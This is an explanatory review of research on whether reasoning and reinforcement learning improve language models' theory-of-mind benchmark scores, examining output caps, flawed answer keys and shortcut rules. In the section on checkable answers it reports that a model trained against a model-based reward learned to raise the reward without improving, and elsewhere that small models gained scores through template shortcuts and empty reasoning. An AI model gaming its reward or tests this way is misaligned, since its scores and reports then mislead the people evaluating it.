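With thinking off, the drop in score when the options are removed is roughly what losing the chance to guess would cause. A model that knows 51% of the answers and picks at random among 15 options for the rest would score about 54%. Guessing cannot explain why the two reasoning models improved without the options. Gong and colleagues conclude that the options lead these models to match instead of deduce. But removing the options also gives a model less to write about, so the improvement may come from shorter reasoning. The published results do not include response lengths for the two conditions, which would help separate these explanations.

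Their second method, Think-to-Match, hides the options while the model thinks and shows them once it finishes or writes "wait" for the third time. The model then picks the option that fits its conclusion. This improved scores on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many questions have several reasonable answers. In one ToMBench story, two girls watch other children on a playground, and one girl smiles at the other. Without the options, the model considered that the smile might mean they agreed to go to the park, which none of the four options mentioned. In another, about a manager who nods to an employee, the model spent part of its reasoning inventing its own options.

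Options do not have a consistent effect on models that answer directly, either. You and colleagues asked 900 questions about nested beliefs with and without seven options, and with extended thinking off:

| Model | Without options | With options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

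When the models answered directly, adding answer options raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy about as much as guessing would whenever it didn't know the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 gained far more than guessing could provide, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost accuracy. Since the effect varies this much even for direct answers, results from R1 and Qwen3-8B are weak evidence for a general rule about how options affect reasoning models.

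### Were some answers unfinished?

The 2,048-token cap on output may have affected more than R1's fourth-order score. The chain of thought counts towards the cap, so a model that is still reasoning when it reaches the cap gives no answer. Gong and colleagues do not explain how they scored such outputs. In the published pseudo-code for both interventions, a run ends at the maximum length whether or not it contains an answer. If they marked these outputs wrong, the cap caused part of the apparent harm from long reasoning.

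This is an inference, but it fits the results well. R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster at about the length where the cap would fall. If the responses had ended without being cut off, their lengths would more likely tail off gradually. Long wrong answers are also most common on high-order questions, which take more steps to work through. The pattern is weakest on ToMBench, whose questions are simpler.

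The cap would also explain why cutting off the thinking helped so much, because forcing an answer gives the model a chance of being right on questions where it would otherwise have reached the cap without answering. Qwen3-32B scored best on Hi-ToM with a thinking limit of 2,000 tokens, which leaves just enough room for an answer before the cap.

Truncated responses could also explain o3's results if the output cap applied to that model, because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output. If o3's true accuracy was 83.8% at every effort level, its high-effort score would fall to 69.3% if 17% of those responses ended without an answer. Similarly, Qwen3-8B's score would fall from 70.6% to 48.1% if about a third of its responses were unfinished. Neither rate is implausible for questions that require tracking five characters through up to three chapters.

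Some details suggest that the cap did not cut answers short. Gong and colleagues label the baseline in their thinking-limit experiment as having no token limitation, so the cap may not have applied there. They also sorted wrong answers by hand into five kinds of error, such as forgetting that a character had left the room, and none of the five is an unfinished answer. However, they don't report how many answers they read or how common each error was.

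*When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports the same problem with the same model family. When thinking was turned on in Qwen3 models without a higher token limit, scores fell on three of six datasets. The paper attributes this mostly to models reaching the limit before they had answered. The datasets included tests of coding, medical knowledge and instruction-following, so the problem can arise without any difficulty in reasoning about other minds.

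Rerunning Hi-ToM with a much higher cap and counting the unfinished answers would test the cap's effect, but nobody seems to have published such a run for R1, o3 or Qwen3. Newer models that reason at length can still do well on fourth-order questions. Lei and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a chain-of-thought prompt at its default setting of high effort, and it answered 84% of fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 20% for R1. This gap doesn't measure how much the cap lowered R1's score, because Gemini 3 Flash is a later model and Lei and colleagues used a selection of 400 questions.

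### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Even without a cap, wrong answers could be longer because hard questions take more work. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. A model writes 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90 right, and writes 3,000 on each hard one and gets 40 right. Its right answers average about 1,600 tokens and its wrong answers about 2,700. This difference doesn't imply that shorter reasoning would help, and cutting the reasoning on hard questions might well lower the score.

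Hi-ToM mixes easy and hard questions in this way. As the order of the questions rises, R1's responses get longer and its accuracy falls. The length of its wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The experiments with effort settings and thinking limits are stronger evidence because they compare different amounts of reasoning on the same questions.

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of R1 and QwQ, which found that wrong answers used significantly more tokens than right ones on problems outside theory of mind. In their own tests, every reasoning model they measured also used more tokens when it answered the reworded ToMi questions wrongly. On MMToM-QA, however, right answers were about as long as wrong ones, or longer.

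On ToMi, R1 switched to a new line of thought more often when it answered wrongly. Its wrong answers contained 9.7 separate thoughts on average and its right answers 6.2. On MMToM-QA the averages were almost equal, at 6.8 and 6.5. A clear gap appeared on only one of the two benchmarks, so long, wandering reasoning probably does not generally lead models to wrong answers on questions about other minds.

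Kim and colleagues consider the questions within each of these benchmarks fairly uniform in difficulty, which would make the explanation above less likely. But o1, for example, scored much lower on ToMi's true-belief questions than on its false-belief ones. If models also write more on the kinds of questions they get wrong more often, that difference alone could make wrong answers longer on average.

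### Effort on other benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested o1 and o3-mini at three effort levels and found no consistent relation between effort and accuracy. The table gives the models' scores in percent.

| Model and test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, ToMi average | 67.8 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| o1, ToMi true belief | 37.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| o1, BigToM | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
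| o1, MMToM-QA | 76.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, ToMi average | 64.0 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, ToMi true belief | 65.5 | 38.5 | 28.5 |
| o3-mini, BigToM | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| o3-mini, MMToM-QA | 55.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 |

The largest change in an overall score was o3-mini's 16.5-point gain on MMToM-QA between low and high effort. Most of the other overall scores barely changed, and o1's scores on BigToM and MMToM-QA each differed by a single question. On true-belief questions, o3-mini's accuracy fell as effort rose, but o1's improved by 12 points. Kim and colleagues write that accuracy on these questions falls as effort rises, which is true only of o3-mini.

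The content of a model's reasoning can matter more than its length. With thought-tracing and a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o scored 20 points higher than R1 on MMToM-QA while using less than half as many tokens.

Lei and colleagues also varied reasoning effort on Hi-ToM, using their procedure for reconstructing each character's view in turn. GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly at all three effort levels, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose slightly with effort, from 97.3% to 98.5%. But the procedure splits each question into small steps, none of which needs a long chain of thought, so these results are weak evidence of how effort affects a model that has to manage the whole problem itself.

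You et al. provide the clearest evidence that reasoning can help with questions about deeply nested beliefs. They note that a question can name four people without requiring four separate inferences. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and each knows that the others saw it, then the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" depends only on that one event. They wrote new stories in which each added name brings in a different event. By this standard, only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions are fully fourth order.

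On the new questions, which had no answer options, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had these average scores:

| Condition | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, extended thinking off | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Direct answer, extended thinking on | 60.5% | 57.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the scores in the top row cover each story as both prose and dialogue, while those for the chain-of-thought prompt cover only the prose versions, and the scores with thinking on may do so too. But that difference alone can't explain a gap of about 40 points. Gong and colleagues argue that complex questions make long reasoning backfire. The questions compared here are more demanding than Hi-ToM's, yet the models did far better on them when they reasoned first.

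## Why are the gains smaller than in mathematics?

Reasoning removed about 70% of the models' errors on mathematics tests but less than a quarter of their errors on theory-of-mind tests, where it sometimes led to more. Flawed answer keys and a low limit on output account for part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from what reasoning training covers, since the gains are also modest in most other subjects outside mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

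### Both gains on one scale

Percentage points are a poor way to compare tests of different difficulty. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 scored 40.6 points above V3 on one mathematics test but only 7.1 points above it on another, where V3 already scored 90.2% and had little left to gain. A fairer measure is the share of errors removed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On ToMBench, V3 scored 0.763 and R1 scored 0.801, so R1 made 16% fewer errors (0.038 / 0.237). On ToMATO, V3 scored 0.782 and R1 scored 0.749, so R1 made 15% more errors (0.033 / 0.218).

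The table applies the formula to V3 and R1, and to Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on. A minus sign means that errors increased. The mathematics scores come from the models' developers, with those for Qwen taken from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The theory-of-mind scores come from Gong and colleagues. AIME is an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier problems.

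| Test | V3 → R1 | Errors removed | Qwen3-32B, off → on | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 → 79.8 | 67% | 31.0 → 81.4 | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 → 97.3 | 72% | 88.6 → 97.2 | 75% |
| ToMBench | 76.3 → 80.1 | 16% | 75.4 → 77.5 | 9% |
| ToMATO | 78.2 → 74.9 | −15% | 73.2 → 71.4 | −7% |
| Hi-ToM | 69.4 → 54.9 | −47% | 58.6 → 68.0 | 23% |

The table shows what reasoning added to 2025 models (V3 came out in the last days of 2024). Memorised problems are unlikely to explain the mathematics gains, because R1 also made 63% fewer errors than V3 on a Chinese olympiad held after V3's training data ended.

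The testing conditions favoured mathematics. Both developers allowed at least 32,768 tokens per answer in their mathematics tests, whereas Gong and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 wherever they could. They also set the temperature to 0, so the models always picked the most probable token. DeepSeek found that reasoning models repeat themselves more at this temperature and used 0.6 instead. The theory-of-mind scores of R1 and Qwen3 may therefore be too low, especially on Hi-ToM.

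Theory of mind looks less exceptional beside the other subjects on which DeepSeek compared V3 and R1:

| Test | Subject | V3 → R1 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 → 65.9 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 59.1 → 71.5 | 30% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.5 → 90.8 | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 42.0 → 49.2 | 12% |
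| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 → 30.1 | 7% |
| IF-Eval | Following format instructions | 86.1 → 83.3 | −20% |

The 16% on ToMBench falls in the middle of this list. Qwen3-32B shows a similar spread. Turning on thinking removed 84% of its errors on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and 50% of those on programming problems, but only 11% on following instructions and 10% on regional knowledge.

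### How much room is left?

A model cannot improve much on a test it has nearly solved. Plain GPT-4o scored 98% on BigToM as filtered by Kim and colleagues, though the high score depends partly on the filter. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the harder questions and drops only 50 whose stories leave out an event that the answer requires. On the remaining 1,200, the best of the 12 models tested scored 89.2%.

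Models have less room to improve on ToMBench than their scores suggest. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports an average human score of 85.4%. If that is the highest score a model could reasonably reach, V3 had 9.1 points to gain and R1 gained 3.8 of them, or 42%. Qwen3-32B gained 21% of the points available to it. These percentages overstate the share gained, because some people will have scored above the average, but they are still well below those for mathematics.

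Errors in the answer keys also limit how much scores can rise. On Hi-ToM, conflicting answers limit a consistent model to 88.5%. Qwen3-32B removed 31% of the errors it could avoid under that limit, compared with 23% of all errors. ToMi has a similar problem. You et al. wrote a program that works out who saw what and compared its answers with the key for 1,998 second-order questions. The program matched the key on all 550 questions that the dataset labels as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the 1,448 that it labels as not requiring it. A model that followed the story strictly would therefore be marked wrong on about 460 questions, nearly a quarter of the total. If the reworded version of ToMi inherited these labels, they could account for some of the reasoning models' low scores on true-belief questions.

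Plain GPT-4o had an All score of 11.1% on FANToM, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the results there. It also cannot explain why R1's score fell on ToMATO.

### FANToM in 2026

Lukas Frei reran FANToM on models from 2026, using 174 of its 870 question sets. The sample kept the same mix of conversation lengths, levels of belief, and information that characters had or had not heard. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers in place of the original text-matching rules, which could mark a correct answer wrong if it was phrased unusually.

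GPT-5.5 had the highest All score, at 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. In 2023, the best model score was GPT-4's 12.3%, and the human score was 87.5%. The 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and humans is unlikely to be chance, because the sampling error is about 3.6 points for GPT-5.5 (174 sets) and about 5.8 points for humans (32 sets).

GPT-5.5 made 63% fewer errors than GPT-4, nearly as large a reduction as in mathematics. The reduction cannot all be attributed to reasoning training, because the models are three years apart and differ in size and training data. The new marking may also account for some of it.

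The models did much better when asked to choose between two beliefs than when asked to list everyone who knew something. Some answers didn't account for who was present. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about it. GPT-5.5 was sometimes too cautious, leaving people off a list unless the conversation explicitly confirmed that they had taken in the information, even when they were present for the remark and someone replied to it in front of them.

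At least one of the marked errors is questionable. In the story, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The correct answer according to the key is no, because Nina was absent when he explained it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena. That answer follows Collin's point of view more closely than the key does. Replying to a reader, Frei agreed that such cases have more than one explanation and suggested that benchmarks evaluate a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

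The number of items with this kind of fault is unknown, so the true gap between people and models could be smaller than 20 points. But people scored 87.5% on the same conversations, so faulty items can account for at most about 12 points of GPT-5.5's errors, unless people made the same mistakes as the answer key.

### Scores of the newest models

You et al. tested the most recent models with published theory-of-mind scores, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. No scores seem to exist for Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. On the new questions about deeply nested beliefs, GPT-6 Sol was the best of four leading models when answering directly, scoring 92.0% on first-order questions and 32.5% on fourth-order ones.

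Models still have plenty of room to improve on these questions, but the human scores don't show how much. Twenty people recruited online scored 58.3% on first-order questions and 6.7% on fourth-order questions, well below all four models. The participants could not reread the stories, while the models had the full text as they answered, so the comparison measures memory as well as theory of mind.

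Chung and colleagues ran a broader evaluation but had models answer with only the letter of an option. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9% across nine benchmarks, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, averaged 71.6%. This ordering is hard to reconcile with the progress on FANToM. It may mean that newer models lose much of their advantage when they cannot write out their reasoning, or that the averages are unreliable.

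None of these scores isolates the effect of reasoning training, because nearly all leading models now undergo it. Some cannot answer without a chain of thought. Of the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested, they could turn thinking off completely only in Claude, and turning it off does not undo the training. A clean comparison needs two versions of the same model, one trained with the reasoning stage and one without, but developers of the leading models do not release such pairs.

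### Checkable answers

Gong and colleagues attribute the gap to theory of mind being "weakly verifiable". A model solving an equation can check its answer by substituting it back in, so further reasoning can correct mistakes. It has no such check on whether a friend is annoyed or tired. They argue that longer reasoning then adds noise and can replace a correct first impression with a wrong one. Kim and colleagues make a similar argument and add that mental states are hidden, which leaves more uncertainty from the start.

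Having checkable answers could matter during training, when the developer has to reward right answers, or later, when the model checks its own steps. The case is stronger for training. The Qwen team used only 3,995 problems in the main stage of reinforcement learning, each with a way to check the answer. Over 170 training steps, the largest Qwen3 model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, which halved its error rate.

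When a program can't check an answer, a developer can have another model grade it, but the model being trained can exploit those grades more easily than a program's checks. DeepSeek used a model to reward helpful answers and found that the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the model being trained had learned to raise its reward without improving.

Checkable answers do not guarantee large gains, though. Tests can show whether a software fix works, yet R1 made only 12% fewer errors than V3 on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek attributes this to including very little software engineering in its reinforcement learning. A shortage of social questions in training could limit theory-of-mind gains in the same way, even if the answers were easy to check.

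The argument about checking steps fits the benchmarks less well. Many theory-of-mind questions have answers that follow from fixed rules. Given a correct record of who saw what, the program by You and colleagues correctly answered all 90 questions in one of their tests. Hi-ToM's answers follow from such rules, unlike ToMATO's, so reasoning should help more on Hi-ToM if checkability is the deciding factor. This was true for Qwen3-32B, where reasoning reduced errors by 23% on Hi-ToM and increased them by 7% on ToMATO. For R1, the change was more favorable on ToMATO, although the output limit may have caused this.

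*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* supports the training side of the argument. In this 2026 study, models had to keep a set of possible beliefs up to date as evidence came in, for example about which part of a circuit was faulty. A program checked the beliefs at every turn. Prompting models to track their beliefs helped little, but reinforcement learning with this check as the reward cut failures by 70.9% on average, about the same share as reasoning removes in mathematics. However, the models were tracking their own beliefs, and tracking someone else's also requires working out what that person has seen.

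### What a prompt already achieves

Reasoning models lose much of their lead when non-reasoning models are prompted to think step by step. The next table splits the gain into two parts. The middle column gives the share of the non-reasoning model's errors that a chain-of-thought prompt removed, and the last column gives the share of the remaining errors that the reasoning model removed. The row for the new nested questions averages four models, each tested with extended thinking off and then on.

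| Test and models | Removed by the prompt | Removed beyond the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, GPT-4o and o1 (high effort) | 33% | −5% |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen3-32B | 26% | 9% |
| Hi-ToM, V3 and R1 | 17% | −63% |
| ToMi, GPT-4o and o1 (high effort) | 19% | 18% |
| MMToM-QA, GPT-4o and o1 (high effort) | about 29% | about 24% |
| New nested questions, fourth order | 24% | 35% |

On FANToM and Hi-ToM, the prompt helped as much as reasoning did, or nearly as much. On the other three tests, reasoning added a further 18% to 35%. The last row is approximate, but it is the row with the newest models and no answer options.

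Prompting does not explain why the gains are larger in mathematics. A non-reasoning model normally writes out its working on a competition problem without being told to, and Qwen3-32B could hardly have scored 88.6% on MATH-500 otherwise. The mathematics figures of about 70% therefore already measure what reasoning adds beyond a written solution. The comparable figures are in the last column of this table, where the highest is half as large.

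One possible reason is that theory-of-mind questions require less reasoning. A model can work out who was present and when the object moved in a Sally-Anne question in a few sentences. A hard AIME problem may require several failed attempts before one succeeds, and prompting does not give a model the skill of recovering from a failed attempt. The larger gains on deeply nested questions, which take more steps, are consistent with this explanation.

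### More reliable or more able?

De Haan and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning models find the right answer more reliably but do not reason about other minds in a new way. They gave several reasoning models the tests that van Duijn and colleagues had used with children. They also wrote new tasks based on small changes to a story that had made GPT-3 fail, because newer models might have seen the published versions in training. The reasoning models were less affected by changes to the wording and the task. They caution that the comparisons were not fully controlled.

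They connect this to an earlier finding that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model answer correctly more often on problems its base model could already solve, without adding fundamentally new abilities. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises the success rate to 80% greatly improves the score on a problem the base model could already solve.

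DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on examples, improved from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. By the end of training, it used words such as "wait" and "verify" five to seven times as often, and "wait" hardly appeared until thousands of steps in. This much rechecking looks like a new habit, but such a habit can raise the success rate without making any new problem solvable. DeepSeek's training records do not include the base model's results over many attempts, which would help show whether it could already solve the same problems.

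Even if the finding is right, it does not explain the gap, because it comes from mathematics and programming, where the gains are large. It would explain the gap only if models already answered theory-of-mind questions consistently, leaving few slips for training to remove. FANToM suggests that they do not. GPT-4o correctly answered all the questions about who could answer in 33% of sets, and all those about who knew a fact in 33%, but it got all the question types right together in only 11%.

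Giving models repeated attempts at each question could show whether reasoning training adds new theory-of-mind abilities, but most of the benchmarks are unsuitable because their answers are too easy to guess. Ten random guesses at a two-option question have a 99.9% chance of including the right answer, and 64 guesses at a question with 15 options, as in Hi-ToM, have a 99% chance. Lucky guesses are rare on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A suitable theory-of-mind test would ask a base model and the reasoning model trained from it questions that have many plausible answers and no listed options.

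## Does reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks produce a general skill?

Reasoning models may gain little on theory of mind because their training contains few social questions. Reinforcement learning on such questions raises scores on the benchmark that supplied them, often by 30 to 60 points. Scores on other benchmarks rise much less, unless their stories closely resemble the training stories, and some fall.

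### One training step

The method is the one behind general-purpose reasoning models, with theory-of-mind questions in place of mathematics. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, training goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 responses, with enough randomness that they differ. Each should have the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another.
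2. A program gives a response 1 point if it has this format and −1 if it doesn't.
3. The program adds 2 points if the answer matches the key, and −2 if the answer is wrong or the format is broken.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the responses with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

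Suppose all 16 responses have the right format but only four have the right answer. Those four get 3 points each and the other twelve get −1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. After normalization, the right responses score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 were right, each would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. Comparing responses within the group therefore concentrates training on questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

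The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, so a model that writes nonsense between the markers and then gives the right answer gets the full 3 points.

### Large gains on similar stories

Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. They generated 2,000 questions, up to third order, with the Hi-ToM program and took the other 1,200 from ExploreToM. They kept all fourth-order questions for testing. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with only the correct answers and no reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy.

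| Model | Hi-ToM, untrained | Hi-ToM, RL | Hi-ToM, SFT | Fourth order, untrained | Fourth order, RL | Fourth order, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5B | 40.7 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3B | 39.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7B | 52.2 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |

After training, even the smallest model beat DeepSeek-V3's score of 58.7% on the fourth-order questions. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have learned to follow four nested beliefs better than one of the strongest models of the time, so there is probably an easier way to answer these questions.

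The SFT results support the same conclusion. Across five models and five tests, SFT scored higher than reinforcement learning in 18 of 25 comparisons, although its training data contained no examples of reasoning. A quarter of the data was enough to bring the 7B model to 88.8% on fourth-order questions. The results are unstable, so differences of a few points between the two methods mean little. A version of the 7B model built for long inputs scored 80.5% on Hi-ToM after SFT on 800 examples, 68.0% after 1,600 and 86.5% after 3,200.

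Lu and colleagues treat three tests as measures of generalisation: the unseen fourth-order questions, ToMi, and ExploreToM stories rewritten as natural prose. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's ToMi score from 54.7% to 74.0%. But ToMi and Hi-ToM stories use nearly the same sentences, in which people enter a room, move an object to a container and leave. A model can therefore improve on ToMi by doing little more than applying what it learned to slightly different stories.

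Neither method improved mathematics, but reinforcement learning raised theory-of-mind scores while largely preserving the models' mathematical ability. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 7B model scored 92.0% before reinforcement learning and 91.6% after it. SFT brought scores close to zero, probably because it taught the models to give only a short answer, such as the name of a container, and word problems require intermediate steps.

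### Right answers with empty reasoning

Lu and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning raised the scores of models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, their responses got shorter, whereas in mathematics responses usually get longer. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy nearly doubled. The 0.5B model sometimes copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave the right answer.

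The 7B models kept writing at length. GPT-4.1 scored the long-input version's reasoning for coherence and accuracy, and the score rose from 0.52 to 0.72 out of 1, about level with GPT-4o's. Lu and colleagues also gave this model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions then rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. Because the final sentence of the reasoning often states the answer, they also tested GPT-4o-mini with that sentence removed, and its accuracy was still 77.3%.

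This second result is weaker than it looks, because the answer often appears before the final sentence. In one printed example, the model writes three times that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope before it reaches its conclusion. The red envelope is also its answer to the fourth-order question. GPT-4o-mini could score well by naming the container that the text mentions most.

### Seven training mixes

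Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, set a harder test of transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each. They used REINFORCE++, which compares each response's reward with the batch average instead of with the rewards of other responses to the same question. They never trained on OpenToM or on the FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters.

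| Training data | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chain-of-thought prompt) | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5 | 93.0 | 71.7 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2 | 24.0 | 81.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
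| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0 | 91.0 | 42.5 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the benchmarks in its training mix. On OpenToM, the seven trained models averaged 59.9%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. With about 600 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance alone would produce a spread like the observed 56.9% to 61.8%. When a mix left out one of the three training benchmarks, the score on that benchmark fell in eight of nine cases.

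The jump on FANToM may involve less learning than its size suggests. Sarangi and Salam describe these questions as having two options, so guessing would score 50%. The untrained model scored 27%, so it systematically preferred the wrong option, probably the one that reflects everything said in the conversation. Reversing this preference would be enough to raise its score to 73%.

FANToM's list questions use the same conversations as its belief questions and depend just as much on who was present. After training on the belief questions, the model got over 90% of them right, but the training did not improve its answers to the list questions overall. It improved slightly at listing who knows a fact (38.0% to 43.4%) and got worse at listing who could answer a question about it (48.0% to 38.3%).

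The title's claim is about small models in general, but only one model of one size was tested. The training sets were also small, so training on thousands of questions from many more sources might still produce a broader skill.

### Why fourth-order questions became the easiest

The model did best on first-order Hi-ToM questions before training, but after training on orders one to three, it did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. Sarangi and Salam call this an inverted difficulty curve and take it as a sign that the model exploits patterns in the templates. Lu and colleagues' 0.5B model also scored higher on fourth-order questions (85.8%) than on Hi-ToM as a whole (70.8%).

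The structure of the stories suggests what the pattern is. In a chapter without conversation, the answer to a nested question is the object's location when the first of the named characters left. A cruder rule ignores the names and always gives the object's location when the first person left the room. That rule is right whenever the first person to leave is among those named. If the names are chosen at random from the five characters, this happens 20% of the time with one name, 40% with two, 60% with three and 80% with four.

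These figures are minimums, because sometimes nobody moves the object between the first departure and the relevant one. In the green pepper story, the pepper was in the blue bottle both when Sophia left and when Jacob left. Always answering "blue bottle" would therefore be right for 40% of the possible first-order questions, 70% of the second-order questions, 90% of the third-order questions and all of the fourth-order questions.

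The table sets the rule beside three of Sarangi and Salam's results, in percent.

| Order | Crude rule, minimum | Trained on order 4 only | Trained on orders 1 to 3 | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35.0 | 73.3 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 52.5 | 77.5 | 48.3 |
| 3 | 60 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 85.8 | 94.2 | 34.2 |

The scores of the model trained only on fourth-order questions rise with the order, as the rule's do, and stay 6 to 15 points above the minimum. This model also lost 31 points on first-order questions, where the rule performs worst. The rule alone cannot explain the results of the model trained on orders one to three, which got 73% of first-order questions right, but a mixture of the rule and proper reasoning could. A model that worked out two thirds of the questions properly and answered the rest from the first departure would score 73%, 80%, 87% and 93% on orders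 one to four, very close to the actual results.

This explanation is an inference, and a fit to eight numbers does not prove it. The calculation does not account for the several chapters or deceptive claims in many Hi-ToM stories. A model might also have learned to name the first container in the story, which often gives the same answer because the first person to leave may not have moved anything.

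The generator's code does not show whether the crude rule holds. The file *Hi-ToM_Dataset / oracle.py* keeps a separate table of beliefs for each order from one to four, so if the rule holds, it is because of how the program updates these tables when an object moves. Another script, *generate tasks*, has settings for the number of chapters and for whether characters talk. It would therefore be easy to generate stories of each type and count how often the rule is right, but nobody seems to have published that count.

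*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. The rule, as described, gives the object's location when the "outermost agent" leaves. Taken literally, the outermost agent is the first character named in the question, and the rule would often fail. For "Where does Alexander think Lily thinks the pepper is?" it gives the blue suitcase, but the right answer is the green pantry. If the names come in random order, the first character named is also the first to leave in only a quarter of fourth-order questions. A score of 99% is far more plausible if the rule gives the object's location when the first of the named characters leaves.

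That rule also makes higher-order questions easier for an honest solver. The more characters a question names, the earlier the first of them is likely to leave, and nothing after that departure affects the answer. If five characters leave in turn, the average position of the departure that settles the answer is 3 for a first-order question and 1.2 for a fourth-order one, so on fourth-order questions a solver can usually stop reading after the first character leaves. The inverted curve is therefore good evidence that the models do not work through the nested beliefs level by level, which would produce more errors at higher orders, but weaker evidence that they ignore who saw what.

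### Training on benchmarks with fewer shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues looked for such rules in eight benchmarks. They showed a language model sample questions with answers, asked it to propose simple rules, and tested each rule on other questions. They counted a benchmark as prone to shortcuts if a rule beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 points. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, gave away the answer. Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM failed the audit.

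ExploreToM has the most obvious shortcuts. More than half of its questions ask which room someone will search or think of, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story correctly answers 98% of these. Two more rules about containers bring the share of all questions answered correctly to 91%. Lu and colleagues' 7B models scored only slightly higher, at 92% to 96% on the unembellished stories. The evidence that ToMi can be solved with shortcuts is weaker. The two rules that Zhong and colleagues print cover questions about where an object is now and where it was at the beginning. These are control questions that don't involve beliefs, and naming the last or first container is the correct way to answer them.

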